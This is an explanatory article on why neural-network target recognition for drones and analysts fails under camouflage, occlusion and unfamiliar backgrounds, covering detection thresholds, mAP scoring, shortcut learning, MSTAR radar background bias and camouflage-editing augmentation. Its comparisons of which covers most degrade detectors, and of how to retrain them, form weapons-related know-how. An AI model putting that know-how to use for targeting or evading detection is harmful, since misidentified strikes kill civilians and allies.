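# Why vision-based targeting fails when camouflage, occlusion or conditions change

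## How a vision system picks out a target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military name for software that finds and identifies targets in data from sensors such as radars, thermal cameras and ordinary video cameras. For camera images, most developers now use neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until the output fits a set of examples. Such a network can search far more imagery than any team of people, but it can miss a tank that is covered by a net, half hidden behind a wall or in a landscape unlike the one in the examples.

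Some of these systems help analysts who have more video than they can watch. The best known is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to process drone footage. Its software marks objects, and people decide what to do about them. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, cites reports that Maven supported the American war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026. Human review can be cursory. Kraus quotes an officer from Katrina Manson's book on the project who described approving the algorithm's findings in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

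Other systems are mounted on the weapon and steer it. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law fits a small attack drone with a camera, a computer and a neural network trained on hours of combat footage. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv in which the pilot selected an old car on a dirt road, saw a red flash on his monitor showing that the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard unit takes over for the last 500 metres, which take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. According to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), the American-made Hornet drone reportedly offers Ukrainian operators a similar sequence, in which the operator may be choosing an object that AI has already flagged. Russian drones and missiles can also lock on automatically and keep homing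 after the operator's link fails, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. Unlike an analyst, who can look at a picture again when in doubt about the software, an operator who has lost the link cannot check the drone's choice of target.

### One image, step by step

A computer receives each frame from a drone's video camera as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Software first resizes the frame to suit the detector, the model that will draw boxes around objects. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compared eight families of freely available detectors on military footage, using images of 640 by 640 pixels. At that size, a tank that spanned 90 pixels in a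 frame 1,920 pixels wide spans only 30, and a good deal of detail is lost before recognition starts.

The detector then draws boxes around the parts of the image that resemble objects in its training examples. It gives each box a class, such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The classifier, the part of the detector that assigns the class, can only choose from a list set by its users or developers. If a type of vehicle isn't on the list, the detector labels it as something else or doesn't draw a box around it.

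Detectors produce many low-confidence boxes, so the developer or user sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards boxes that score below it before anyone sees them. The rest appear as outlines over the video on an analyst's screen. In a guidance unit, one box becomes the aim point, and software follows it from frame to frame and steers towards it. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes such a unit as a computer that compares the camera image with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to match. This describes the steering fairly, but the comparison is less direct, because a neural network doesn't store pictures of tanks to check the image against.

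### Training on labelled images

Training sets the numbers in the network. To prepare for it, people draw a box around every object of interest in a collection of images and name each object. KIIT-MiTA, the collection used in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), holds 1,700 drone images, each with a text file listing the coordinates and class of every object in the image. Engineers divide such a collection into a training set, a validation set for checking progress during training and a test set that they hold back until the end.

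During training, the network produces boxes and labels for an image, and a program measures how far they are from the ones people provided. The program then adjusts each of the network's numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of rounds, engineers freeze the numbers and put the model to work, and it learns nothing more unless someone retrains it.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe the procedure as fitting a function. The input x is the list of pixel values, the output y is the label, and training looks for a function f with f(x) = y on the examples. For a classifier, the result is an estimate of p(y|x), the probability of a label given the pixels. The model learns a statistical rule about which arrangements of pixels went with the word "tank" in one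 collection of pictures, whereas a programmer writing rules by hand would have to define a tank by its tracks, hull and gun turret. Any regularity that predicted the word in those pictures can become part of the learned rule.

One illustration is a curve fitted through eleven points. Where the points lie close together, the fitted curve stays near the true one. In a wide gap between two points, no data constrain the fitted curve, and a flexible function such as a deep network may swing wildly. It still returns a value there, with no indication that the value is a guess.

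Training images of military vehicles are often scarce. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) had 24 training images for each of 15 vehicle types, and started from a detector already trained on large general image collections. By contrast, the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine, as Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. But hours of footage are a poor measure of variety, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and footage from one war shows the vehicles, fields and paint of that war.

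### How evaluators score a detector

Evaluators run the finished detector on the test images and compare its boxes with the ones people drew. They usually measure how well two boxes agree by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0.

Suppose a person draws a box of 100 by 40 pixels around a tank, including its gun barrel, and the detector's box stops where the barrel begins and measures 72 by 40. The IoU is the shared area of 2,880 pixels divided by the combined area of 4,000, or 0.72. In some images, Liezenga and colleagues' detectors, trained on civilian pictures, left out the barrel in this way and scored lower even though they had found the vehicle. The researchers doubt that the difference matters much in operations, which seems right when an analyst is looking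 at the boxes on a screen.

With a minimum IoU, commonly 0.5, each box counts as either correct or a false alarm, and each real target without a correct box counts as a miss. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the detector reported.

Suppose a test set contains five tanks, and the detector returns six boxes labeled "tank". From highest to lowest confidence, the boxes actually contain a tank (0.95), a tank (0.90), a tractor (0.80), a tank (0.60), a shed (0.45) and a tank (0.30). The fifth tank gets no box.

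| Threshold | Boxes kept | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision summarizes the ranked list in one number. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to go down the list from the highest score, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. Here each correct box raises recall by a fifth, so it adds a fifth of the precision at that point to the area. The tank without a box adds nothing. The area is therefore (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5, or about 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. If trucks had scored 50 on the same test, the detector's mAP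 over the two classes would be 59.

Two versions of mAP are in common use, and they give very different numbers. The lenient version accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The strict version repeats the calculation at ten minimum IoUs from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results, so the box without the barrel would pass at five of the ten. The best detector in the comparison by Liezenga and colleagues scored 29.3 under the lenient version and 15.9 under the strict one, on the same footage. A reader who sees only "mAP" cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak detector or the strict version. A score of 59 also does not mean that the detector finds 59 percent of the targets.

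### Misses against false alarms

Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a system in the field uses only one. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.25 adds two tanks to the detections, along with a tractor and a shed. No threshold keeps all four tanks and excludes the tractor, because the tractor scored higher than two of the tanks. Changing that ranking requires a better model or other information.

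One common way to choose a threshold is to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *TargetFinder* (2026), a paper on finding buttons and menus in screenshots, describes the method. The thresholds in the table give F1 scores of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.73, so the method selects the lowest threshold, which also accepts the tractor and the shed. It does so because F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight. F1 is twice the number of correct boxes, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses.

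That is reasonable for buttons on a screen but hard to defend for a weapon. A miss leaves an enemy vehicle in action, and soldiers may die as a result, but another drone may find the vehicle later. A false alarm that leads to a strike can kill the driver of the tractor or a friendly crew, and the strike cannot be undone. This danger is real in Ukraine, where RFE/RL describes drones attacking trucks on roads that civilians also use. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after the detector draws a box. When Stein and colleagues used a detector to label training images, they accepted boxes with scores as low as 0.35 and then corrected the mistakes by eye. A guidance unit has far less room for false alarms if nobody checks its detections.

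Small error rates also add up over many images. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that is right on 95 percent of image patches and needs 30 patches to cover one item. The chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Errors in successive video frames are not, so it would overstate the problem for a drone. But a drone on a long patrol looks at many separate places, most of which contain no target, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms.

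### Type and allegiance

A correct detection can also lead to an attack on an ally. If a detector labels an allied Leopard 2 as a Leopard 2, evaluators count a success. The classes in the test by Stein and colleagues are vehicle types, including the T-90, Leopard 2, M1A2 and CV90, and don't distinguish allied vehicles from enemy ones. Liezenga and colleagues went further and merged military and civilian vehicles into the single class "vehicle", noting that a human operator would then have to judge the threat.

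A vehicle's allegiance is inferred from its type, markings, location and direction of travel, or from other intelligence. Type alone is often not enough, since both armies in Ukraine drive T-72s, but it still matters. Pierson, in *Sensing the Threat*, draws on experience as director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to note that an analyst can often work with "tank" or "truck", while targeting requires telling a T-72 from a T-90, with legal and escalation consequences. Markings are easy to change. RFE/RL names forest-green paint and the letter "Z" as obvious cues for a network to pick up, but either can be painted on or removed. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not also detect school buses. Developers therefore want a model that ignores changes of paint on a military truck but still distinguishes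 it from a civilian truck of the same make, even though paint may be the main visible difference.

Engineers who test counter-drone systems treat classifying a target's type and determining whether it is friend or foe as separate functions. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024) lists both, and the possible answers for the second are friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.

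For the second question, armed forces have a separate radio technology called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft or ship decodes it and sends back a valid reply. The current American version, Mode 5, encrypts both signals, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a document from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. Paint, netting and poor light don't affect IFF, but it can only confirm friends. As *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) explains, it fails when the transponder is off or someone jams the signal, and a civilian truck has no military transponder. A missing reply therefore doesn't prove that a target is hostile, and neither does a vehicle's appearance. DOT&E expects commanders to combine Mode 5 with other methods, some of which need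 no cooperation from the target. Camera recognition is one of the methods that need no cooperation.

Militaries can mistake friendly forces for enemies without using computer vision. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation and did not mention a vision system.

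### Brittleness

A vision system is brittle if a change that would barely trouble a person makes it perform much worse. In 2020, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, described brittle AI more generally as AI that "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions", as quoted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The comparison with a person separates brittleness from difficulty. A detector that fails in thick fog is not brittle for that reason, because a person can't see through thick fog either.

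Stein and colleagues trained a detector on vehicles without camouflage. Under the strict rule, it scored 86.6 mAP on 190 test photographs of such vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of the same seven types under foliage, netting or special camouflage covers. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still plainly visible in the photographs. It is less clear whether a person could have told one netted tank from another, and the researchers did not test this. Claims about how well people would do often rest on judgement. For example, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, was giving an expert opinion, not an experimental result, when he told RFE/RL that people easily see through the stripes on Russian trucks.

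The complaint predates today's deep networks. Pierson also uses the word "brittle" for the target recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s, which was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain.

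## What the network learns to look for

A vision system becomes brittle partly because of what training rewards. Given n labelled images, the training program looks for the function f with the smallest average error,

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where L is the error on one image. The formula contains no term for why an answer is right. If the tanks in a collection tend to stand on sand, using the sand lowers the average error, and so may using a colour of paint, a surface texture or the angle from which the drone usually filmed. A cue that predicts the right label in the training images but not in general is called a shortcut.

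### Sand against shape

Suppose an army photographs tanks and trucks in a desert. The tanks drive across country, so 95 percent of them are on sand. The trucks keep mostly to paved roads, so only 5 percent are on sand. One rule is to call any vehicle on sand a tank and any other vehicle a truck. Another is to go by the vehicle's shape. Because the vehicles are small and blurred, this second rule is right only 90 percent of the time, but it is equally accurate in any landscape. The table applies both rules to 100 new tanks and 100 new trucks in the same desert, and to the same number of each in a forest without sand.

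| Place | Rule | Tanks found | Trucks called tanks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Sand | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Desert | Shape | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Forest | Sand | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Forest | Shape | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Training on desert pictures favours the sand rule, and a test on new desert pictures would too. In the forest, the sand rule labels every vehicle a truck. Half of its labels are still correct, which hides its failure to identify any tanks.

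A real network can use both cues, but here even the best combination of them gives the same answers as the sand alone. Suppose tanks and trucks are equally common and, for each type, shape and ground vary independently. Sand then multiplies the odds of a tank by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the absence of sand divides them by 19. A tank-like shape multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.10, or 9. A tank-shaped vehicle in the forest therefore has odds of 9 to 19 of being a tank, a probability of 0.32, so the network classifies it as a truck.

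If a sharper picture lets shape give the right answer 97 percent of the time, shape multiplies the odds by about 32, and the same tank in the forest scores 0.63. The network now gets it right, though a user who had set the threshold at 0.7 would still not see the box. Shortcuts should therefore harm detection most when targets are small, distant or blurred.

### Background, texture and pose

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) was an early test of how a change of background affects image recognition. It used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, taken by fixed wildlife cameras that are triggered by an animal's heat or movement. The researchers trained a classifier on ten sites, then tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine new sites with the same kinds of animal. The classifier mislabelled 19 percent of the animal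 pictures from the familiar sites and 41 percent of those from the new ones.

When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8 percent at familiar sites and 20 percent at new ones, so the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. The experiment can't show whether the remaining gap came from the little ground left around the animal, from other differences between sites, such as lighting and camera angle, or from both. Training on four times as many images per site raised accuracy on the cropped pictures from new sites only from 80.6 to 83.4 percent. Detectors' performance dropped less at new sites, from about 77 mAP to 71 under the lenient rule.

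*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes a more controlled experiment on texture. The researchers used software to give one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up an answer from small neighbouring patches of the picture. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 95.9 percent of people's answers and 22.1 percent of those from ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

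The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After this training, it chose the shape 81 percent of the time. The architecture had not changed, so the preference for texture came largely from the training images.

Camera angle can also mislead a network, because people photograph most objects from a few customary sides. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, made computer images of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, against a plain background. An ImageNet classifier named 83 percent correctly in common views. In random positions and rotations, it was right only 3 percent of the time for the median object. That figure exaggerates the problem for ground vehicles, since many random poses show a fire engine on its roof or far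 from the camera. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to cause an error, which is more relevant to a circling drone. The classifier made far fewer errors on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. Adding the misclassified poses to the training images did not help much with other objects of the same class.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that failures like these are symptoms of one problem, and demonstrated it with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when position no longer predicted the shape.

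At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures favours the rule people intend. An ordinary test set can't distinguish the rules either, because engineers usually draw it at random from the same collection, where every cue still works. To find a shortcut, they need pictures in which the cues point to different answers. The example is a little contrived, since a CNN could not have learned the position rule, as the researchers acknowledge. But they also cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals and did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

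Geirhos and colleagues argue that a larger dataset does not necessarily remove shortcuts, because it can repeat the same bias many times. Stein and colleagues also link shortcuts to the drop in detectors' performance when conditions change, including their own detector's drop on camouflaged vehicles.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

When several rules fit equally well, chance can determine which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices during training. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7 percent, with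 a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated one.

The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on familiar data but may behave differently elsewhere. A sound rule then scores just as well as a fragile one, and training may return either. The desert example is a different problem, because there the sand rule scored higher.

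The effect varied with the test. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, the copies' average scores differed very little. Yet any two copies gave different answers for about half the pictures, compared with a quarter of ordinary pictures from the same classes. Low accuracy explains some of this, since the copies were right only 26 percent of the time and there are many possible wrong answers. Still, retraining a detector already in service may change the mistakes it makes in the field, even if its test score stays the same.

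### Newer networks

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) revised the claim about texture. It criticised the images that gave one object the texture of another, because the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object and carried fragments of the other object's shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

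A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when the researchers smoothed away texture. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts, it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. On this evidence, older CNNs depended mostly on local shapes, such as a wheel or an ear, and less on texture than the earlier study had suggested.

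Modern training raised ResNet-50 to 62 percent on the shuffled pictures. A vision transformer, a network that compares patches from across the image, reached 64 percent, so the newer architecture brought little advantage over better training. CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with their captions, reached 76 percent and came closest to people overall. The pictures were ordinary photographs, chosen because another ResNet-50 had recognised them with high confidence, and the results may not apply to vehicles seen from a drone.

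The older claim that networks rely on texture holds up better for satellite and aerial images, where removing texture greatly reduced accuracy. But many of the classes were fields, housing areas and other types of land that people would also recognise partly by texture, so the test does not show how a vehicle detector works. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) still lists distribution shift among the weaknesses of large pretrained vision models.

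### MSTAR and the ground around the vehicle

The best-documented military example comes from radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground from echoes that an aircraft collects along its path, and it works at night and through cloud. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public collection of SAR images from the 1990s that covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry vehicle and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle in the middle of a square of ground 38 metres wide.

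Under the standard operating condition, researchers train a classifier on radar images taken looking down at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees in similar surroundings. Many networks now get about 99 percent right. Extended operating conditions add another change, usually a steeper angle, different equipment on the vehicle or a different version of the vehicle. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests under eight extended conditions, including a new one for a change of scene. The table compares A-ConvNet, an established network for radar images, with the paper's own network, HDANet, which learns to separate the vehicle from the ground.

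| Condition | Difference between training and test | A-ConvNet (% correct) | HDANet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Viewing angle of 17°, then 15° | 98.1 | 99.6 |
| Depression angle | Viewing angle of 17°, then 30° | 89.5 | 96.3 |
| Azimuth | Only a tenth of the training images | 64.0 | 76.8 |
| Gaussian noise | Strong noise over the whole image | 71.4 | 92.7 |
| Random noise | Random values in a quarter of the pixels | 91.8 | 97.4 |
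| Configuration | Other equipment on the vehicle | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Version | Other versions of the vehicle | 96.3 | 98.4 |
| Occlusion | Blank squares on or near the vehicle | 74.8 | 86.5 |
| Scene | A different grassland | 69.1 | 94.8 |

A-ConvNet's accuracy was 98.1 percent on the standard test but 69.1 percent on new grassland, even though all the scenes were flat grassland. With only three types of vehicle in the test, guessing would have scored 33 percent. When the researchers used a filter to remove the ground and the shadow from the images, accuracy fell to 94.9 percent on the standard test but rose to 85.3 percent on the new grassland, which shows that the ground had helped the network only on the familiar test.

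Researchers have known since 2004 that the background in MSTAR images reveals which vehicle is present. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this again with a modern network. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a strip of ground less than five metres wide around the edge. After training on these strips, the network correctly identified the removed vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

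This proves that the ground contains the answer, but a network that can see the vehicle might still ignore the ground. In an earlier study by the HDANet group, *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues trained eight networks on whole images and divided the credit for each answer among vehicle, shadow and ground. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that replaces all three regions with noise, restores them one at a time and records how much each changes the score for the right class. A region's Shapley value is its average effect over all six possible orders.

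The ground's share ranged from 27 percent in one network to 50 percent in ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the vehicle contributed only 27 percent. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest test accuracy of the eight networks, so a buyer who chose by test score would have picked the one that depended most on the ground. The exact shares may be imprecise, because an image with a region missing is unlike anything in the training data.

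It is only partly clear why grass reveals the type of vehicle. The height, density and moisture of vegetation affect the radar echo. Li and colleagues found that the contrast between vehicle and ground varied by vehicle type, in much the same way in the training and test images. When they evened out the contrast, the networks used the ground less, but the larger networks still used its texture. According to Shaya, the details of the collection that might explain the pattern are not public.

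ATRNet-STAR, a newer and more varied collection of radar images, has the same weakness. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained a network on the two simple scenes, where it got 96.8 percent right on images held back from training. On the other three, a factory site, a city and woodland, it got 22.8 percent. A second network, trained and tested only on a square around the vehicle, got 30.8 percent in the new scenes, so the background had been misleading the first one. But cropping the images recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The squares still contained some ground, so the background's full effect may be larger. Even so, most of the loss probably has other causes, including changes in how the vehicles appear.

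Pretraining on radar images did not fix the problem either. SARATR-X, a transformer-based model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR images, the same as Shaya's first network. On the strips of ground alone it scored 79.2 percent, six points more than that network. In Shaya's early tests, features from the vision-language model CLIP and a radar counterpart did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task.

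### The tanks and the weather

In a more famous story, a network supposedly learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. In a common version, the US Army wanted software to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers trained a network on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it correctly sorted every photograph they had held back from training. In the Army's own tests, it did no better than chance. Somebody then noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

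Geirhos and colleagues call this the "tank legend". The details vary, and the story is usually told without naming a team or identifying photographs that anyone could examine. The writer Gwern Branwen, who traced its published versions, concluded that it probably never happened. The mechanism is still plausible, and MSTAR provides evidence of it that researchers can check.

### When context is good evidence

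Using the surroundings can be sensible, and people do it too. They recognise objects faster where they expect to find them, as Geirhos and colleagues note, although they suffer much less than networks when the context is missing. For a blurred vehicle a few pixels wide, context may be most of the available evidence. In the desert example, ignoring the sand would have doubled the error rate from 5 to 10 percent.

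Whether context remains good evidence depends on why it appears with the target. A vehicle's shape determines its shadow, so the shadow is informative in almost any landscape. The filter that removed the ground from A-ConvNet's images also removed the part of the shadow that showed the T-72's gun barrel, and accuracy on T-72s with unfamiliar equipment fell from 96.7 to 91.4 percent. The link between tanks and sand is weaker because it reflects the terrain and the habits of one army in one campaign. It fails when the front moves or when crews start parking under trees. The link between grass and vehicle type in MSTAR is weaker still. It exists only because of how the images were collected, so the grass is no evidence about a vehicle anywhere else.

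If habits change and sand no longer distinguishes tanks from trucks, changing sand's factor from 19 to 1 corrects the calculation. The probability that the tank-shaped vehicle in the forest is a tank then rises from 0.32 to 0.9. But a trained network has no separate setting for sand, because the numbers that encode the ground are mixed up with those that encode the shape. Engineers usually have to retrain it with pictures from the new place.

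Even where the habit persists, a rule based on it fails on the exceptions. All five of the sand rule's false alarms in the desert were trucks that had left the road. The rule would have classified them as tanks no matter how clearly the camera showed their shape.

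## Foliage, netting and new paint

Vehicle crews can also deliberately create exceptions to the rules a vision model has learned. Unlike sand or grass in the background, a net, a cut branch or a coat of paint changes the appearance of the vehicle itself, which a sound rule should rely on.

### What camouflage does to an image

Camouflage can hide parts of a vehicle, lower its contrast with the surroundings, or give it an unfamiliar surface. Most camouflage does more than one of these. A net over a tank covers the wheels, roughly matches the trees behind it, and gives the smooth hull a ragged texture.

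Hiding parts of a vehicle leaves the model with less information to identify it. If branches cover the turret, the visible hull and tracks may fit several types of tank equally well.

Lower contrast makes the parts of a vehicle that are still visible harder to detect. The first layers of a vision network respond mostly to differences between neighbouring pixels, such as those along a vehicle's outline. Suppose a hull with a brightness of 60, on a scale from 0 to 255, stands in front of grass with a brightness of 120. Covering the hull with a net of brightness 110 reduces the difference at the edge from 60 to 10. If camera noise also shifts each pixel by about 10, the network can hardly tell the outline from the noise. People lose the outline too, which is why armies have long painted vehicles in the colours of the landscape.

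Unlike foliage or netting, unfamiliar paint can leave the whole vehicle in plain view. Black and white stripes, for example, usually raise the contrast, but they also add strong edges unrelated to the truck's shape where the training images showed flat green. Networks that rely heavily on texture or small local details are likely to lose the most accuracy. The effect depends on distance, because from far enough away the stripes are narrower than a pixel and blur into grey.

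### A pattern that people notice at once

People recognize a striped truck as a truck because they know that paint doesn't change the object underneath. A network lacks this knowledge, so if green paint was associated with trucks in its training images, other paint makes it less likely to classify a vehicle as a truck.

Suppose 96 percent of the trucks in a training collection are plain green, and so are 20 percent of the other objects. Trucks and other objects are equally common, and colour and shape vary independently. A truck-like shape multiplies the odds of a truck by 9. Green paint multiplies them by 0.96/0.20, or 4.8, so a green truck gets a probability of 0.98. If the colour can't be seen and the model ignores it, the shape alone gives 0.90. But a colour other than green multiplies the odds by 0.04/0.80, or 0.05. A striped truck then has odds of 0.45, a probability of 0.31, so a model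 with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't display a box around it.

In this example, showing the wrong colour lowers the model's score far more than hiding the colour does. The calculation favours the model in one respect, because it treats stripes like any other non-green colour. A real network may never have encountered a striped vehicle, so its score could take any value.

### Seven vehicle types under cover

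Stein and colleagues, at the Dutch defence research organisation TNO and Radboud University, provide the best measurement of how much camouflage affects detection. Their detector's score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 mAP under the strict rule, but this drop combines results that differed between several kinds of cover.

The researchers trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage. They searched the web for photographs of the same types under camouflage and found enough for seven: the T-90, Leopard 2 and M1A2 tanks, the PzH 2000 and M109 howitzers, the CV90 infantry vehicle and the Fennek, a wheeled scout car. All except the Fennek have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks, so those six are easy to confuse.

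Of the 303 test photographs, 93 show foliage, 141 show netting and 69 show multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, such as ordinary and thermal cameras. The detector scored 54.1 on foliage, 60.4 on netting and 75.4 on multi-spectral covers. The overall score of 56.8 is lower than the average of these three scores, probably in part because mAP gives each type of vehicle equal weight and the researchers found multi-spectral covers on only four of the seven types.

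Stein and colleagues explain the pattern by shape. Branches and nets break up the silhouette and the edges that a detector uses, whereas a multi-spectral cover changes the surface but leaves most of the outline intact. On this explanation, an unfamiliar surface alone lowered the score by about 11 points, and the loss of shape lowered it far more. The comparison is rough because the uncamouflaged score of 86.6 is for all seven types, and the researchers give no separate uncamouflaged score for the four with multi-spectral covers, which do not include the T-90.

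The researchers think the detector's main difficulty was telling one vehicle type from another, because most of the photographs are ground-level close-ups with the vehicle in plain view. The drop might be much smaller than 30 points for an analyst who only needs to know that there is a tank in the picture. The type matters more for a weapon, because the list includes both Western tanks and a Russian one. The published scores don't show how often the detector mislabeled a netted T-90 as a Leopard 2, or the reverse. They also don't separate wrong labels from badly placed boxes, which lower the strict score too.

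### Adding the camouflage by computer

There are few photographs of camouflaged vehicles to train on, so Stein and colleagues made substitutes with image-editing models, which alter a picture according to a written instruction. They instructed two models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add foliage, netting or a multi-spectral cover to the training photographs without changing the vehicle or the scene. Each edited picture kept the label of the original, so nobody had to identify the vehicle again.

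For comparison, they made a much cruder set by drawing evenly spaced black bars across the photographs at random angles, covering 20 to 40 percent of each image. The bars force the detector to recognise a vehicle with parts hidden but look nothing like camouflage, so they help to separate the effect of training on hidden parts from the effect of training on the look of leaves and nets.

The researchers trained new detectors on different mixtures of real and altered pictures. The mixture with one quarter altered pictures worked best overall. The table gives mean scores from three training runs, which used that mixture in every row except the last. The "adapted" Qwen is a version the researchers trained further on examples of real camouflage.

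| Pictures added to training | No camouflage | All covers | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Adapted Qwen edits | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Adapted Qwen edits, half of the mixture | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

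Qwen's edits raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without lowering it on uncamouflaged ones. This gain recovers less than half of the 30 points lost. Black bars alone raised the score to 62.6, so nearly half of the gain did not require realistic camouflage. Combining the bars with Qwen's edits also gave 69.9, which suggests that the edits had already trained the model on vehicles with hidden parts.

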